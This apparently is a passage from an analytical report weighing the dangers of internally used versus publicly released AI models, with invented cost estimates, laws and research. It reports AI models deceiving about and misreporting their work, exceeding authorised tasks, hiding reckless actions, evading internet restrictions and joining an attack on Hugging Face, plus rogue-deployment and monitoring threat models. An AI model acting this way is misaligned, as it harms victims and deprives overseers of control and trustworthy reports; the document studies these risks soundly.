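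The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so safeguards don't explain the weak result.

The trial bears on claim (c) because release can only multiply the help a model gives each person. A model that adds nothing to what novices can learn from the internet still adds nothing when millions of them have it. But a 1.4-fold improvement could matter if many people made serious attempts. The trial also did not test whether AI helps experts, and its models date from mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the result is not evidence that today's models are safe to release.

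### How long can withholding a model help?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model can't stop others from publishing a similar one. The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the longer others are likely to take.

The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI published a comparison of hacking skills. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate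 for hacking, based on GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. The true gap may also be larger than any of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests use simple set-ups rather than the coding software developers train their models to work with. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking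 than the strongest closed American models.

Even if the gap between frontier and open-weight models were twice as large, withholding a model would delay wide access to similar abilities by about a year at most. The open-weight equivalent would probably be harder to control. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that such models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

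A delay of several months can still be useful. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers who know such a model is coming can use the delay to get fixes to users faster. Similarly, Anthropic said it studied its most capable model before offering it more widely so that it could design safeguards before attackers had access.

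Withholding a model may also lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up. Some developers improve their models by training them on a stronger model's answers. This practice, called distillation, is harder when they can't use the stronger model. Anthropic counts unauthorised distillation as misuse, and its September report mentions one case involving its most capable models. Nobody has measured how much of the open-weight models' progress depends on distillation.

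### How release can reduce harm

Release lets outsiders see what a model does. Reporters and campaigners could count Grok's images within weeks because the images were on a public website, and X tightened its rules during the outcry, but nobody could count the pictures people made privately in the Grok app. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack likewise depended on the records OpenAI gave them.

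Outside testers can also find faults that the developer missed. An open-weight model is especially easy to examine because testers can run it themselves without an invitation. But a fault in a hosted product is easier to fix, since the developer can change the product for everyone. With downloaded weights, people who want to exploit a fault can keep using the old copy after it is found.

Defenders need capable models too. Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release models after the spying campaign, and says its investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues see wider benefits in open-weight models, including more competition and less concentration of power. This partly answers METR's worry about a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful AI.

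The clearest example of release helping a defender is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

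Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which often can't replace their software quickly even when they know about a weakness. Large technology companies can react much faster. The same release might therefore make a company like Hugging Face safer and a hospital less safe.

Restricted release could help defenders without giving attackers the same access. Anthropic has a programme that lets verified security workers use its models for tasks its safeguards might otherwise block. But such a programme helps only those who join before they need it. Hugging Face needed a model in the middle of an attack and could download GLM-5.2 without anyone's approval.

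## Why do developers keep using models they will not release?

Developers keep using these models mainly because the models are useful in their own work, and because a company expects its staff to be less dangerous than strangers. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. It then gave selected organisations access and kept using the model itself, but would not sell it to the public.

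Decisions like this are evidence of how developers weigh the two views. A company that withholds a model must think that releasing it would add some danger or cost. If the company keeps using the model, it accepts whatever danger comes from the model's access to the company's systems.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

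A software maker can fix a flaw like this, but a criminal who finds it first can use it against everyone who runs the software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model because the skills that help defenders could also speed up attacks if anyone could use them. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix their flaws before attackers had a similar model, which it expected to happen soon. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations.

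The partners' terms restrict them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitors their hacking requests but doesn't block them, because blocking would get in the way of defenders. For models with similar skills that it sells to everyone, it planned to block most requests for working attacks and requests with almost no innocent use, such as building a computer worm. Anthropic accepted weaker safeguards for the partners because it had chosen them.

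Anthropic judged that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model.

Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's systems. It had not held such a review for any earlier model. Staff began using the model on 24 February. One day is a short time to examine such a capable model, but the review shows that Anthropic thought internal use had risks of its own.

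The partners also had the model before 7 April, when Anthropic published its official risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critical forum post, argues that their access began well before that date. The Glasswing announcement, published the same day as the assessment, supports this, saying that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

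Restricting a model to approved users doesn't always keep others out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of them, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

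### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone. It first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky Opus model.

By September, Anthropic was offering one model under two names. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, Claude Fable 5.1 has been on general sale since 1 September, while only vetted organisations may use Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to a Claude Opus model. Mythos has looser safeguards for security workers and researchers.

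Passing a request to Opus gives some protection even if Opus agrees to help, because Opus is weaker at hacking. In its safety report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests it reported. It also described both models as having the strongest overall hacking skills of any it had released.

The public can therefore use a model with those skills, as long as the safeguards prevent misuse. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because it lacked such safeguards. If a reliable way around Fable's safeguards spread online, its release would give anyone access to something close to Mythos 5.1.

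OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. It released the model publicly but gave its strongest hacking functions only to a small group.

| Arrangement | Who may use it | What it will do | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview inside Anthropic | Staff | Coding, research, data generation and security work | Company code and computing power, but no permission to manage access controls |
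| Mythos Preview for partners | About 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more | Security work, which Anthropic monitors | Software and systems that the partner connects |
| Fable 5.1 | The public | Refuses high-risk requests or passes them to Opus | Tools and systems that the customer connects |
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations | More of the high-risk requests | Tools and systems that the organisation connects |
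| GPT-6 Astra | The public, with a small group for its strongest hacking functions | Advanced hacking only for that group | Tools and systems that the customer connects |

Outside the company, these arrangements mostly change who may use the model and what it will do. They put few limits on what it can reach, because customers connect it to their own systems. A vetted security team might give Mythos 5.1 access to a bank's entire network, which is much more than most Fable customers could offer. Vetting the team reduces the risk of misuse but not of misaligned action.

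On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its programme for verified security workers and divided it into three levels of access. Project Glasswing's members moved into one of these, and other security teams can apply for the level that suits their work.

### What withholding leaves in place

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined whether Mythos Preview might take harmful actions nobody asked for. It left out harm from outside use because the model had not been generally released. It also concluded that copies of the model were unlikely to spread harmful plans to one another over the open internet, partly because few people were using it. Withholding a model can therefore reduce misaligned action as well as misuse, which counts against claim (b), that release adds nothing once affordances are fixed.

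Anthropic staff used the model for research, training other models, security and work on safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls. But Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the assessment considered, and that limits on its tools and permissions alone could not rule out any of them.

The assessment covered six ways the model could do serious damage, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Another was a lasting "rogue deployment" inside the company. Anthropic rated its monitoring only weak protection against this. Its strongest reassurance, which it rated moderate, was that the model probably wouldn't use such a deployment to do harm. So on this risk, Anthropic relied more on the model's inclination than on limits to its access.

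Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-behaved model yet, but thought it probably posed the greatest risk of misaligned action of any model it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Because Mythos Preview was so reliable, staff let it do more and checked on it less often. This reasoning is close to the argument for judging danger by access, although Anthropic had withheld the model to prevent misuse.

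In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk of misaligned action as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised the rating to low, later explaining that incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were by then heavily using Mythos 5 and a newer unreleased model, Model 2. The August report also described unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

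Withholding a model doesn't protect its weights from theft. Anthropic has a two-person rule for access to weights and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes would be slow and easier to notice. But it designed this protection to stop most criminals and unsophisticated insiders. It acknowledged that it would need more security to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who know of flaws that defenders haven't found.

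### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Mythos Preview had skills that customers might misuse. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that the model had failed to meet its safety standards. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that gives the same reason.

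Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately report what it had done. Rai also writes that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that it sometimes used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

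GPT-6.1 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra in other ways. It wrote better, handled complicated jobs on its own and was less prone to "laziness". OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said there was a trade-off because the company wants a model that persists when a task gets hard but stays within its limits. The research model that attacked Hugging Face in July was also persistent.

Even if no customer is malicious, release can increase the number of misaligned actions, because the public gives a model far more work than a company's staff do. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview hiding its reckless actions, or being dishonest about them, in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. To use invented totals, a company that received a million responses a day would see at most two such cases daily, while a public product that gave a billion could have up to 2,000. Many customers would also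 be worse than an AI company's engineers at noticing that a model had lied about its work.

This supports claim (c), that release is the main multiplier of harm, for a reason unrelated to criminals. But individual failures may be worse inside the company. An agent that oversteps in a customer's inbox might send an embarrassing email, while one that oversteps in a research system might change how the company trains its next model.

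Digital Trends reports that OpenAI was investigating the causes of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems and hoped to build future GPT-6 models from the same base model. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, though one cannot tell from its name whether it came from that base. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's staff stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that staff may use models that would not meet it. That policy is reasonable for employees who are looking for a model's faults, but harder to defend if the model works as an agent with access to the company's research systems.

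### Decisions to stop internal use

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused internal use of a long-running model, one that can keep working on a task for long periods. The pause addressed the risk of misaligned action inside the company, which would have remained if OpenAI had only cancelled a release.

Developers have also paused training and testing. In late September, OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for separate reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its riskier training tasks on pre-release models for several weeks and built new monitoring for them. The company restarted its internal hacking tests only after moving the high-risk ones to better-isolated machines.

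| Decision | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public | Misuse by the public | Misuse by people with access, misaligned action inside the company, theft |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Misuse and misaligned action among customers | The risks of any continued internal use, theft |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model | Misaligned action and misuse inside the company | Theft, and the same risks if use resumes |
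| Anthropic pauses its riskier training tasks | Misaligned action during those tasks | The risks of other internal use, theft |

Developers sometimes stopped running a model or changed what it could reach when they worried about what it might do by itself. When they worried about what customers might do with it, they restricted who could use it or strengthened its safeguards. Developers therefore seem to think that danger depends partly on what a system can reach and partly on whether it has been released.

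### Why these decisions don't show which danger is greater

A company may choose to use a model but not release it even if it thinks most of the danger comes from internal use, because internal use may also bring most of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that internal use gives a company 100 units of benefit and 50 units of expected harm, while release would add 30 units of benefit and 40 of harm. The company would do best to use the model without releasing it, although internal use would account for more than half of the total expected harm if it did both.

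A developer may also ignore some of the harm its models do to others. If one of its agents breaks into another firm's servers, that firm suffers much of the damage, while the developer keeps the benefit of the agent's work. The developer might therefore continue a risky internal use that outsiders would want it to stop.

The benefits of using a model internally can be large. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that they were, on average, about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Answers varied widely, and Anthropic estimated that its overall research speed had less than doubled, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Even so, a company that stopped using such a model would lose a large benefit.

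### Commercial reasons for withholding a model

A model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its developer as a secret than as a product. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release such models because doing so could help competitors. This would widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can use, even if nobody at those companies thought release was dangerous.

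Anthropic's Model 2 shows that a company may withhold a model for ordinary reasons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed the model in a 186-page risk report on 14 August. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them, and did not say that it was too dangerous to sell.

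The evidence for a commercial motive is weaker for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access to Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves. That would be an odd way to keep the model from competitors, even though the terms limited them to security work. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. But the free use was partly good business, because it introduced large companies to a model they would later have to pay for, at $25 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

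Anthropic had also settled on its security explanation before it announced the model. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic planned to give defenders early access because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it is poor evidence of the company's private motives. But Willison, who did not have access to the model, found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

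Safety and commercial interest both favored shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI could have done it for either reason. By shelving the model just before a developer conference, OpenAI lost a chance to show off a new product. But a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. Releasing a model that misreported its own work could have brought more legal trouble and driven customers away.

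Outsiders could judge motives better if they knew how companies use the models they withhold. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report what work these models do, how long they run without human direction and what share of internal computing power they use. If a company said a model was too dangerous to release but gave it much of that computing power and left it to work alone for days, fear of misaligned action would be an unlikely reason for withholding it. The reason could still be fear of misuse or a wish to stay ahead of competitors, and the figures alone would not show which. Companies may not want to publish details that could reveal their research plans to competitors, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive ones to regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

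## Can release be counted as one more affordance?

Release can be counted as an affordance if "affordances" means everything that a model's copies and users can reach together. If it means what one running copy can reach, release is something different, and it can add danger even when no copy gains a tool.

Counting release as an affordance would settle the disagreement. Release doesn't change a model's skills, but afterwards more people give it instructions, connect it to their tools and point it at their targets. Those people, tools and targets are all things a system can use or affect, so release might simply give the model a great many affordances at once.

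Sharkey and colleagues come close to this position, since they list how widely a system is distributed as one of the factors that determine its affordances. They give the example of a model that can explain how to build a biological weapon. Publishing its weights doesn't add to the model's knowledge, but it may give access to someone who will follow the instructions.

Official release status can also be a poor guide to danger. If a company publishes a model's weights and nobody downloads them, the model is public but no more dangerous than before. In 2022, by contrast, the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered it through a hosted service (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). Anyone with a leaked copy could then run the model, even though the company had not officially released the weights.

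### Whether this makes the affordance view true by definition

If users count as affordances, nothing could be evidence against the affordance view. Grok produced fewer images after X limited the tool to paying users, which seemed to be evidence against claim (b), that release adds nothing once affordances are fixed. But someone who counts users as affordances can reply that the affordances weren't fixed, because Grok had lost users. The same reply would work for any harm that followed a release.

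A definition this broad can still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues wanted auditors to review every change that might let a system do more harm, and with this definition one rule can cover both connecting an agent to the internet and opening it to the public. The definition is much less useful to a company deciding whether to spend money on isolating its agents or on vetting its customers, since both would count as limiting affordances.

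Stix and colleagues make finer distinctions in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, treating affordances, permissions and deployment context as separate factors and giving separate advice on limiting each. Context covers where a system works and what it does there. For example, an AI that transcribes old documents for an army is less worrying than one in the same army's targeting system. None of the three factors is the number of people using the model, so release would need a fourth.

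### One copy and all copies

The circularity disappears if per-copy and total affordances are counted separately. Per-copy affordances are what one running copy can use or affect, including the person who reads its output. Total affordances are what all running copies can use or affect, whoever runs them.

Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees has a coding agent with a terminal and one set of passwords. The company then sells the agent to a million customers, who each give it a terminal and one set of passwords. Each copy has the same affordances as before, but the total across all copies has grown about a thousandfold.

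If each copy's affordances are held fixed, claim (b) is an empirical claim, and it is almost certainly false, because release can increase danger without giving any copy a new tool. Release leads to more runs, so a failure that happens once in a million runs will happen more times. It also brings new users, some of whom will want to do harm, and they can teach one another how to get around the safeguards.

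When an agent works for a thief, it is clearer to treat the thief's wishes as part of inclination, together with any aims the model has of its own. Someone could instead say that the agent has different affordances from one working for an accountant, but then any difference between users would become a difference in affordances, and the argument would be circular again.

If total affordances are held fixed, claim (b) is close to true by definition. But it no longer conflicts with claim (c), that release is the main multiplier of harm, because release is often the fastest way to increase total affordances. A developer can also increase them without releasing anything, by starting a million agents of its own. Copies that work together may reach more than they could separately, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did in July.

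### What the research on release supports

Solaiman's 2023 paper describes six levels of access to AI systems that generate text, images or other content.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the system exists | All use, unless the system leaks |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system, or larger versions of it, over time | When the next stage begins |
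| Hosted | Enter requests and read the results | Filters and who keeps access |
| Cloud or programming interface | Build software on the model and sometimes retrain it | Limits on use, and tracking of suspicious users |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model on their own machines | Very little |
| Fully open | The same, with the training data and other components | Very little |

In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the possible harms.

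Solaiman writes that more open systems are likely to reach more people and so are more likely to cause harm. This supports claim (c) more than claim (b). But moving down the table changes several things at once, including who can use the model, what they can do with it and which safeguards they can remove, so comparing rows can't show how much any one of them matters. Solaiman's main worries about fully closed systems are that they concentrate power and that outsiders can't examine them, so the paper is little help in judging what an unreleased agent might do inside a company.

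In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that access determines outcomes more concretely than release does. By "access" they mean people's ability to use the model, whereas the affordance view is about what the model can reach. They ask whether people can afford to run the model, whether they have the skill or software to use it, and whether it does what they need, such as working in their language.

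Cost alone can make a large difference to who can use a model. In early 2025, the chips needed to run the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000, while its developer charged at most 27 cents per million input tokens for a hosted version. For most people, the cheap hosted service therefore mattered more than the freedom to download the weights.

This fits the idea that release matters because of what it makes possible. But Solaiman and colleagues also state that when more people can use a model, more people benefit and there are more potential attackers, and that scale affects the developer's ability to deal with misuse. These effects could occur even if each copy's affordances stayed the same, which counts against (b).

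In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that whether a model is safe depends largely on its context. Someone might ask a model for an urgent email containing a link. The model has no information about whether the link leads to an invoice or a fake login page, so to avoid writing phishing emails it would have to refuse to write emails at all. This supports judging a model together with its surroundings, as the affordance view does.

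They also suggest that open and closed release may not differ much in safety. Both make a model public, so this is not a comparison of released and unreleased models, and it does not amount to claim (b). Their essay is mainly about misuse, where the context includes who is using the model and why. Release changes that context because strangers can then use the model as well as the company's employees. They do allow for some differences between open and closed release. The developer of a closed model can look for misuse in its records, and open models add substantially to the risk of intimate images made without consent.

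*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with many of these points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model itself. AISI's tests support this, since different models behaved differently in the same set-up.

### Adding the two risks together

None of this research separately quantifies the danger of internal use and the danger of release. A joint estimate requires both to be in the same unit, such as dollars lost per year.

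*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for estimating the harm from misuse. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. It adds up the results and multiplies the total by a figure for the type of release. This figure is 1 for public access through a programming interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights.

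That last figure combines the number of users with what each can do, such as removing safeguards, so it can't be used to test claim (b). The method also covers only harm that people intend. If nobody outside the developer can use a model, its estimated misuse by outsiders is zero, however many agents the developer is running. Harm from internal use therefore needs a calculation of its own:

- Expected loss from internal use = runs × chance of a breach per run × cost of a breach
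- Expected loss from misuse = users × share who are malicious × rise in their chance of success × cost of each success

Suppose a developer runs its agents internally 1 million times in a year. Each run has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking into an outside organisation, and each breach costs $50 million. The expected loss from internal use that year is $50 million.

The developer then releases the model to 100 million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Each of these 10,000 people makes one serious attempt at a crime that costs its victims $100,000 if it succeeds. If the model raises their chance of success by one percentage point, there are 100 more successful crimes, costing $10 million. If it raises the chance by five points, there are 500 more, costing $50 million, the same as the cost of internal use.

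A model might fairly easily raise the chance that an attack succeeds by five percentage points if the attack has several steps. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step, because the attacker has to complete them all. If an attack has four steps and each works half the time, the whole attack works about 6 per cent of the time. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 60 per cent, that figure rises to about 13 per cent, an increase of nearly seven points.

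Researchers often report a ratio instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the chance of success with AI by the chance without it. A ratio of 1.5 adds five percentage points for attackers who succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI, but only 0.05 points for those who succeed once in 1,000 attempts. At that lower rate, misuse in the example would cost $500,000. The same 50 per cent improvement can therefore make misuse as costly as internal use or far less costly.

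### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

Stronger safeguards on the public product reduce misuse without affecting what the developer's own agents do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the reduction. Each attacker will spend only a limited amount of time on an attempt, and the chance of success rises with the time spent. Safeguards use up some of that time, so some attackers fail or give up. If nine in ten malicious users gave up, misuse would cost $5 million, a tenth as much as internal use.

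Clymer and colleagues warn that safeguards can become more or less effective as the pool of attackers grows. Suppose someone publishes a trick that makes the new safeguards useless. The expected loss from misuse that year is about $9 million if the developer fixes the problem within a month, and about $28 million if the fix takes six months.

Giving agents more tools can make either internal use or public misuse more costly than the other, depending on which version gets the tools. If wider access raises an internal run's chance of causing a breach to five in a million, internal use costs $250 million, and the public version would have to give attackers a rise of 25 points for misuse to cost as much. If the public version gets the tools instead, and they give attackers a rise of 20 points rather than 5, misuse costs $200 million and internal use still costs $50 million.

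Release also adds misaligned actions by agents working for honest users. If each of the 100 million users starts 100 runs a year, that makes 10 billion runs, 10,000 times as many as inside the developer. At the same one-in-a-million rate, those runs would cause 10,000 harmful incidents. At $50 million each, the incidents would cost $500 billion, about as much as an estimate Anterola and colleagues cite for all cybercrime worldwide. That isn't believable for one model, so customers' agents must fail less often or do much less damage per failure.

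But they don't need to do much damage for the total to matter. At $5,000 each, 10,000 incidents cost $50 million, the same as internal use. A customer's agent could do $5,000 of damage by deleting a week of somebody's work.

Customers' agents may well fail less often than internal ones. OpenAI saw a hundredfold reduction when it tried its coding product's set-up. With that reduction, each incident would have to cost $500,000 for the total to reach $50 million. But customers can connect an agent to almost anything. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the combination of tools, permissions and message channels can account for a large share of an agent's risk, though it bases this on an illustrative example rather than measurements.

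| Invented case | Internal use | Misuse by the public | Agents of honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $50 million | $50 million | Not counted |
| Safeguards make nine in ten attackers give up | $50 million | $5 million | Not counted |
| Internal agents get more tools | $250 million | $50 million | Not counted |
| Attackers get more tools | $50 million | $200 million | Not counted |
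| Honest users' agents cause 10,000 incidents at $5,000 each | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

A developer usually goes on using a model after releasing it, so the losses in each row should be added together. In the last row, release adds $100 million to the expected total, raising it from $50 million to $150 million. Giving the internal agents more tools adds $200 million without release. With these figures, claim (a), that a model can be dangerous without release, is true and claim (b) is false. Claim (c) is also false, because the extra tools add more than release does. If the attackers got those tools instead, release would add at least $200 million and (c) would be much more plausible.

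The example leaves out theft and misuse by employees. Theft matters particularly because a stolen model can be misused in some of the ways listed in the second column, even if its developer never released it.

### Why one very large loss changes the comparison

Two risks with the same average harm can differ in how much that harm varies from year to year. In the starting example, misuse causes about 500 extra crimes every year. Internal use causes one breach a year on average, but if the runs are independent, a given year has about a 37 per cent chance of no breaches and a 26 per cent chance of two or more.

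Agents' failures aren't always independent, though. Hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack after others had found a way in. If breaches come in clusters like this, the yearly average can stay the same while most years have none and a few are much worse.

A possible catastrophe makes the average even less informative. Suppose each internal run also has a one-in-10-billion chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. This adds $100 million to the expected annual loss from internal use, tripling it. But the actual loss from this risk in any given year would almost certainly be zero, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being $1 trillion. A developer might be able to compensate the victims of 500 crimes costing $100,000 each, but not the victims of that disaster.

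Misuse could lead to the same disaster. If each malicious user has a one-in-100-million chance of causing it, the expected loss from misuse also rises by $100 million, and the two risks are equal again. The ranking then depends on which of two tiny probability estimates is more accurate.

Where each copy works could matter more here than how many copies there are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the importance of the systems an AI interacts with among the factors in how severe a loss of control could be. A single agent that controls a power grid may be able to cause a disaster that a million agents drafting emails could not.

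A company could therefore estimate the average harm and also set a limit on the worst outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues mention one such safety goal, that no single failure should cause loss of life. That goal would be a reason to restrict any copy, inside or outside the company, that could do irreparable harm, even if ordinary misuse does more harm on average.

### Inputs that nobody has measured well

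Even a long record of safe internal use leaves much uncertainty about the risk. If a developer completes a million independent runs without a breach, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The expected loss from internal use in the example could therefore be up to $150 million. The record provides almost no evidence about a one-in-10-billion catastrophe, because a developer making a million runs a year would wait 10,000 years, on average, to see one.

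In Anthropic's hacking tests, about one run in 23,500 was harmful. At that rate, a million runs would cause about 43 breaches, which would cost more than $2 billion at the example's price of $50 million each. But hacking tests are a poor guide to other work, and the actual breaches may have cost far less than that. Nobody has published a comparable rate for ordinary internal work.

The number of malicious users is just as uncertain. Anthropic's count of accounts banned for hacking leaves out attackers the company didn't notice, and some of the banned users might have committed the same crimes with other tools.

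Even a randomised trial may be too small to measure how much a model helps. A rough calculation from the 2025 trial of laboratory novices gives a range for AI's effect from about ten points worse to about seven points better. The trial therefore couldn't rule out the five-point rise that makes the two risks equal in the example. It also tested biology rather than crime.

Estimates of the cost of a successful crime also vary widely. Anterola and colleagues cite a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year for cybercrime worldwide, while the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024 reporting $16.6 billion in losses, or about $19,000 per complaint. If each crime in the example cost $19,000 instead of $100,000, the model would have to raise attackers' chance of success by about 26 percentage points before misuse cost as much as internal use.

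The effect of release itself is the least supported input to Anterola and colleagues' model. They chose their own figures for how much restricted access reduces harm and how much open weights increase it, and they say that data from incident records and safeguard audits should eventually replace these figures.

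## Do laws and company rules apply at release or earlier?

A developer may owe some duties long before release, but most of the detailed duties still start when outsiders get the model. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that mention developers' internal use of their models, and the EU AI Act probably covers some internal use. Under the state laws, a developer that releases a model must publish a report on it. A developer that only uses the model internally sends the government a confidential summary and decides much of what goes in it.

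None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before using a model internally. Only the European code of practice directly ties a duty to a change in what the model can reach.

### Why product law starts at the sale

Product law usually starts to apply when the maker sells the product, because a product that stays in the factory rarely hurts anyone outside it. A sale is also easy to prove and date, and by then there is a finished version to test. An inspector can buy a kettle from a shop and assume that next month's kettles will be much the same.

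Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have inherited these assumptions, which fit an internal model badly. The developer may never sell the model. It may also retrain the model every week and connect it to new tools, so there is no finished version. And an agent under test can reach other people's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. If the duties begin at the sale, the developer doesn't have to test a model for safety until the model has already had weeks of access to the company's systems, and it never has to test a model it doesn't sell.

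Other regulators start earlier. In the United States, nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies send the regulator their trial plans before testing begins.

### What the laws require

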